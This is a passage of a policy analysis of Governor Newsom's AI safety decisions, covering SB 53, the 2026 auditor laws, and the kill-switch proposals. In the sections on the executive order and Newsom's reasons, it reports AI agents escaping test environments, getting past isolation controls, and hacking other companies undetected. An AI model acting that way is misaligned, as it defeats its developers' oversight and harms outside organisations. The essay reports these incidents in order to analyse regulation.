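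The message does not mention the size threshold, smaller models or high-risk uses, even though these had been Newsom's first objections to SB 1047. In 2024 he feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he wrote that SB 53 would give Californians "greater confidence that frontier AI models are responsibly developed and deployed". He did not promise safety from smaller models, but he was still reassuring the public with a law that had the same gap as SB 1047 and weaker protections.

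His objection about evidence was better addressed. His office's press release describes the expert report as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models' capabilities and risks, which is close to the language the office used when it promised the work in 2024. On Newsom's account, the missing analysis now existed and the new bill followed from it. The report's three leaders cautiously supported this in a joint statement, writing that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify".

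A few days earlier, at an event in New York with former President Bill Clinton, Newsom spoke of a bill on his desk that struck "the right balance". He did not name the bill, but it was probably SB 53. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," he added, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation also quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

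### Whether the threshold had stopped bothering him

The experts Newsom asked for advice may have persuaded him that thresholds were necessary. But SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a test of company size, a kind of test they had advised against. They had also recommended independent verification, which legislators removed before the bill reached him. So if Newsom was following their report, he was following the parts that would burden companies least.

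The provisions for updating the law do not explain the difference either. SB 1047's yearly updates would have been binding, while under SB 53 the Department of Technology only recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes another bill. The department has more freedom in what it recommends, and can suggest replacing compute with a measure such as a model's abilities. That addresses one of the experts' criticisms of SB 1047, but if Newsom vetoed that bill for being too rigid, it is not obvious that he would prefer this one.

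In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom could have taken this as a partial answer to his 2024 objection, but the finding puts no duty on anyone. The bill's July version would have required the Attorney General to promptly send the legislature a proposal if such a risk appeared.

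SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation. A crude threshold does less damage if a company wrongly covered by it only has to publish some documents, rather than hire auditors, build a shutdown system and risk a large fine. So Newsom could have sincerely disliked the threshold in both bills but thought it justified a veto only when combined with SB 1047's burdens.

SB 53's lighter duties address his complaint that SB 1047 went too far, but not his complaint that it missed dangerous small models. If a law limited to large models makes people complacent, a weaker law with the same limit is worse, because it carries that risk while offering less protection.

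### What the signing shows

The signing is fairly strong evidence that the size threshold alone did not decide the 2024 veto. If Newsom had thought any law with such a threshold was worse than no law, he should have vetoed SB 53 too, unless the experts had changed his mind. There is little sign that they did, apart from his general praise for their report. The evidence that his complaint about small models was not decisive is stronger still, since his office helped negotiate a bill that covered fewer of them.

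It is much harder to tell what did lead him to sign. Someone sincerely worried about innovation would have accepted a law that cost companies little, but so would someone who wanted to avoid a fight with the industry, because the largest developers supported SB 53, were silent or could accept it. Newsom signed over the objections of several trade groups and denied OpenAI the broad exemption it wanted, which suggests he didn't simply do what companies told him. But by then legislators had already removed most of the provisions that would have been expensive, partly after talks with those companies.

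The politics also favored signing. Transformer pointed out beforehand that if Newsom ran for president in 2028, he could present himself to Democratic voters as willing to take on big technology companies. The same article quotes Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". A light law let him claim credit without seriously upsetting potential donors. This may be why Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, gave SB 53 about a 75 percent chance of becoming law by the end of September.

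Newsom's remark that the law did "not enough" doesn't quite fit any of these explanations. If he meant it, he might have supported a stronger bill, but he presided over negotiations that weakened it. He may have accepted the strongest bill he thought he could get without driving companies away, or he may have made the remark to satisfy the bill's disappointed supporters. His later decisions are better evidence of his views than the remark is.

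### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 review of the law, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois (Ziosi, 2026). Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group, co-wrote the review. It also reports that some once hypothetical risks are now documented. For example, AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

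The reviewers are sympathetic to the law, and some have since moved to organizations with a stake in it. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, another of the writers works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI. Still, the reviewers write that serious work remains. They say California needs better ways to evaluate models, must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

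The concern about incidents arises because the law defines them narrowly. A company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's database without hurting anyone, the incident might meet neither test. The state could then miss the kind of early warning the law was supposed to produce.

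The reviewers also say the law empowers the government to verify what companies tell it. That seems overstated, because SB 53 requires no audits and gives the state no right to see redacted text. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises a different problem, that the regular summaries of internal risks could become a formality. Large developers have to send them even when nothing has changed, and officials who do not analyze them may miss important information among the routine documents.

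OpenAI asked for a way around California's rules in 2025, but by August 2026 it was praising them. It said that the law's requirements "reflect core protections" that should apply consistently to developers of the most capable models, as quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*. It wanted states to pass similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that tougher rules would create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. SB 53 provides little such protection, since its expensive duties start at $500 million in revenue.

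The best evidence on how the law is working is not yet available. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the threshold are due by 1 January 2027, the month Newsom leaves office. The state will also begin publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027.

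## Why did Newsom revive parts of the bill in 2026?

Newsom went further before the first yearly reviews of SB 53. In September 2026 he signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems and told a state agency to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, a measure he had vetoed as part of SB 1047. In November the agency recommended a kill switch and much more. Of these measures, only the two September laws had passed by early December, and they require the least of AI developers.

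### Two laws and an order

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported both signings on 11 September. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with enough expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both laws regulate auditors but do not seem to require any frontier developer to be audited, since Newsom's office was still presenting mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal in November.

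On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. Part of it sets deadlines for carrying out the two laws. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the rules under which organizations can apply for certification, and until 1 December 2027 for what appears to be the auditor registry. The rest gave the agency 59 days to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Newsom wanted to know whether at least four ideas were technically feasible and likely to work:

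1. placing independent verifiers inside the labs of all large frontier developers;
2. having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already had to produce;
3. requiring a kill switch for frontier models, which an outside verifier would keep testing;
4. making companies report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) promoted the order as a way to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". But the order put no duty on any company, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that it "does not require a shutoff yet". A governor can direct state agencies, but putting new duties on private developers normally requires a law.

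Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers. Jason Goldman, the White House's first digital chief, had also led product work at Google and Twitter. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, designs legal and technical systems for governing AI. Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office under President Biden, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

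Nelson praised the order for addressing "not whether to govern AI, but how". In 2024 Newsom had given his experts a broad subject and no deadline, but in 2026 he named the measures that interested him and allowed less than two months. This left little time for new research and suggests that he had already mostly chosen his direction. All four advisers welcomed the order when he appointed them, so their later support for the recommendations is weak as independent evidence.

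### The November report

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The agency had consulted the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services.

It is unclear which companies the new rules would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for the state to set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that includes a start-up with one small biology model, and it would answer Newsom's 2024 complaint about smaller models. But the announcement also mentions overseeing "powerful AI models". A CalMatters story, carried by Lost Coast Outpost as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), says that developers of "large AI systems" would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

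Neither account includes a figure for training compute, cost or revenue. The shutdown duty apparently keeps a size threshold, but it is unclear whether the baseline standards have one. "All AI companies" could mean only that no large developer may opt out. That seems the likelier meaning, because Newsom had asked about "large frontier developers", SB 53's term for companies above its compute and revenue thresholds.

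The shutdown proposal would require companies to have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their own models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to act. A company loses money for every hour that a popular model is offline, so it has more reason than the state to play down a danger. Still, an order to a company can't stop copies that other people have already downloaded, and a kill switch doesn't help until someone notices a problem. Newsom wrote in his executive order that some AI agents had been hacking other companies "undetected for months", and a kill switch would not have helped during that time.

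That makes testing and reporting more important than the switch. Outsiders would test models during training, development and deployment. The state would license these auditors and could revoke their licenses. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, because they want the labs to keep working with them. The agency therefore asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company could no longer choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.

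Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of SB 53's usual 15 days. The whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The report also suggests funding CalCompute, the public computing cluster first planned in SB 1047, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors.

The proposal that goes furthest beyond SB 1047 would regulate recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The successor might then design a better one, and people could lose track of what the models can do and why. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice.

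The state would not use its power to impose the cap until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the proposal a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but that overstates it.

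The campaigners want an immediate cap, because by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. This is a good objection if the state can't see the danger coming. Figures on computing power would show how much research a company had handed over to machines, but not how capable those machines had become. An immediate cap would also be difficult, because the law would have to distinguish an AI that designs its successor from one that helps a human programmer.

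### Whether any of it becomes law

Newsom raised the idea of a special legislative session in September, and by late November he said he was "ready to go". *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (Focal News, 2026) quotes him telling the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." A governor can call legislators back to Sacramento but can't make them pass anything, and their leaders had not publicly committed to a session.

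On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another CalMatters story, mentions two senators with their own proposals. Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom planned another executive order for the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws he thought might pass within a few months. With a new legislature taking office on 7 December, the decision on a special session looked likely to fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

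Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His pledge did not include a special session or mention a cap on self-improvement. Xavier Becerra 2026's *Artificial Intelligence* had called for a process that "includes industry input but is not captured by it", which leaves him plenty of room to weaken the proposals.

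### How the measures compare with the vetoed bill

Most of the revived measures were in SB 1047 in some form, and Newsom's veto message did not object to them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | SB 1047 | Objection in the veto message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified or registered auditors | Law | State rules for auditors | None |
| Mandatory outside checks | Recommended, at all stages | Yearly audit, by a firm the developer hired | None |
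| Company shutdown capability | Recommended, with a demonstration | Required | None |
| State power to order a shutdown | Recommended, for emergencies | Attorney General could ask a court | None |
| Incident reports | Recommended, within 48 hours | Within 72 hours | None |
| Protection for contractors who report dangers | Recommended | Included | None |
| Cap on self-improvement | Recommended as a reserve power | None | None |
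| Size threshold | Unclear | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Main objection |

Newsom can therefore support a kill switch now without contradicting his veto letter. The 48-hour deadline and the state's power to order a shutdown are stricter than the bill he vetoed.

But if he never minded these duties, it is odd that SB 53, which his office helped negotiate, had no shutdown requirement, outside audits or protection for contractors. Perhaps he thought the measures weren't needed yet. Or perhaps he had an objection he left out of his letter, such as the cost to companies or the effect on open-weight models, which he had publicly worried about before the veto.

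All four ideas in Newsom's executive order concern the developer and its models, despite his stated preference for regulating uses. He did sign laws that same month on chatbots for children and AI in the workplace. But under the order, a verifier inside a lab would check a model the same way whether customers used it to run a power grid or to answer e-mails. In 2024 he had criticized SB 1047 for not distinguishing between such uses.

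### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom's main reason was that the danger had become visible. His order cited attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies. According to Kuang, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirmed that the company's models, while being tested, had got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack that company.

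These incidents are better evidence than anything legislators had in 2024, when critics could fairly call the danger hypothetical. They show that developers can lose control of their own models and fail to notice, though they don't prove that AI could cause mass casualties. They also involved the leading companies, which were SB 1047's main focus. None of the events that changed Newsom's policy involved the "smaller, specialized models" he had warned about in 2024.

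The state might have learned of the incidents sooner under SB 1047, because companies would have had to report some losses of control that injured nobody, which SB 53 does not require. But companies can't report attacks they haven't noticed, so even under the stricter law the state would have learned of some incidents late.

Newsom also blamed the federal government. *Newsom issues executive order to rein in AI 'before it's too late'* (AJ, 2026) quotes his statement that the federal failure to act should alarm Americans, "especially when AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation", and that "the stakes are too high to wait or delay action". But federal inaction was not new, so it does not explain why he wanted stricter rules in September 2026 than a year before.

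His view of the economic cost had also changed, at least in public. At Dreamforce in 2024, he worried that SB 1047 could cost California its lead in AI. The 2026 order opens by citing that lead, again with the figure of 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, but now presents it as proof that growth and regulation are "fully compatible". He also uses SB 53 as evidence, but that law required little more than many companies were already doing, so its first year provides almost no evidence about the cost of mandatory audits or a cap on research.

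### A reversal or a kept promise

Kuang called the order a "change of tune" on measures Newsom had vetoed two years before. This is a fair description of Newsom's actions, since he vetoed a bill that required a shutdown capability and yearly audits and then asked for both.

In the order, Newsom describes steady progress from the experts he convened in 2024 to their report, then to SB 53 and the verification laws, without mentioning SB 1047 or the veto. His promises at the time partly support this account. Days after the veto, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) noted his commitment to work with legislators, experts and academics on rules with a better empirical basis. He did convene experts, signed a law that drew on their work, and asked for more when the evidence grew.

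Newsom's promise explains the verification laws best, because his first group of experts had recommended independent outside checks in June 2025. It explains the kill switch less well, since those experts made no recommendation on it. It also doesn't explain the year in between. If Newsom was simply following the evidence to stronger rules, he could have asked legislators to keep outside audits in SB 53, with his own experts' support.

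Few supporters of strict rules seem to have held the veto against Newsom in November. Newsroom America quotes Jay Shooster, who runs the advocacy group Citizen Safe AI, saying that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law. The article draws on two releases from the governor's office, so it contains a lot of praise, but several of the people quoted wanted him to act before he left office. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged him to call a special session or use the powers he already had.

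### What happens when everything changes at once

Under the policy-judgment reading, Newsom would change course because the evidence had changed; under the industry-pressure reading, because the companies' wishes had; and under the political-calculation reading, because public opinion had. By September 2026, all three had changed. Several industry leaders had even endorsed a call for a slowdown from one of their peers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

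To see how much this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives each of the three readings a one-third chance. She thinks Newsom has a 60 percent chance of proposing strict rules if the thing he responds to has changed, and a 10 percent chance if it hasn't. If only the evidence had changed and he had proposed strict rules, her belief in policy judgment should rise to 60 ÷ (60 + 10 + 10), or 75 percent. But everything had changed, so the chance was 60 percent on every reading, and her belief should stay at 60 ÷ (60 + 60 + 60), or one-third.

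The changes were also connected. The incidents probably caused much of the alarm, and both gave companies a reason to ask for rules before legislators imposed harsher ones. Even if Newsom cared about only one of these changes, the others would have appeared alongside it. His conduct in 2026 is also limited evidence about 2024, because a governor who is about to leave office may respond to different pressures from one with more than two years left.

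The timing offers some evidence that political ambition alone did not lead Newsom to ask for a kill switch. He had political reasons to sound tough on AI by May, when *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* (Smith, 2026) described him as walking "a very fine political line" ahead of a probable presidential bid. But his AI order that spring covered how the state buys and uses the technology, and he asked for a kill switch only after the incidents became public. The timing does not show whether he was responding to the incidents themselves or to voters frightened by them.

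Some of the proposals also go against what companies wanted. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published three days after the order, listed "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals and called for the United States to lead on shared global standards. Two months later, Newsom was promoting a report whose proposals would let a single state cap that kind of research. If he had only done what the companies asked, he would probably have stopped at transparency and voluntary testing.

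However, OpenAI also said that it supported pacing frontier AI development with help from government. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's first expert group, said the company was "encouraged" by the report's attention to independent evaluation. The proposals that companies might dislike most are still recommendations. Newsom will not have to enforce a cap or order a shutdown, and Becerra will have to deal with the companies' objections.

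Reviving parts of the bill was an easy way for Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, to look strict. He released the report in Washington and used the announcement to attack President Trump, as one would expect if he was thinking of a national audience. The setting doesn't prove that he was, though, because he also wanted Congress to adopt the framework, and a governor who sincerely wanted that would have gone to Washington too.

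Calling a special session would have been more revealing, because Newsom would have risked a public failure and a fight over the details. His explanation, that he wanted "something that actually would produce a result", is reasonable for a governor with only weeks left. He had less of an excuse in September, when he had more than three months left and had already raised the idea. He chose to get recommendations first, which used up most of the time he had to sign a law.
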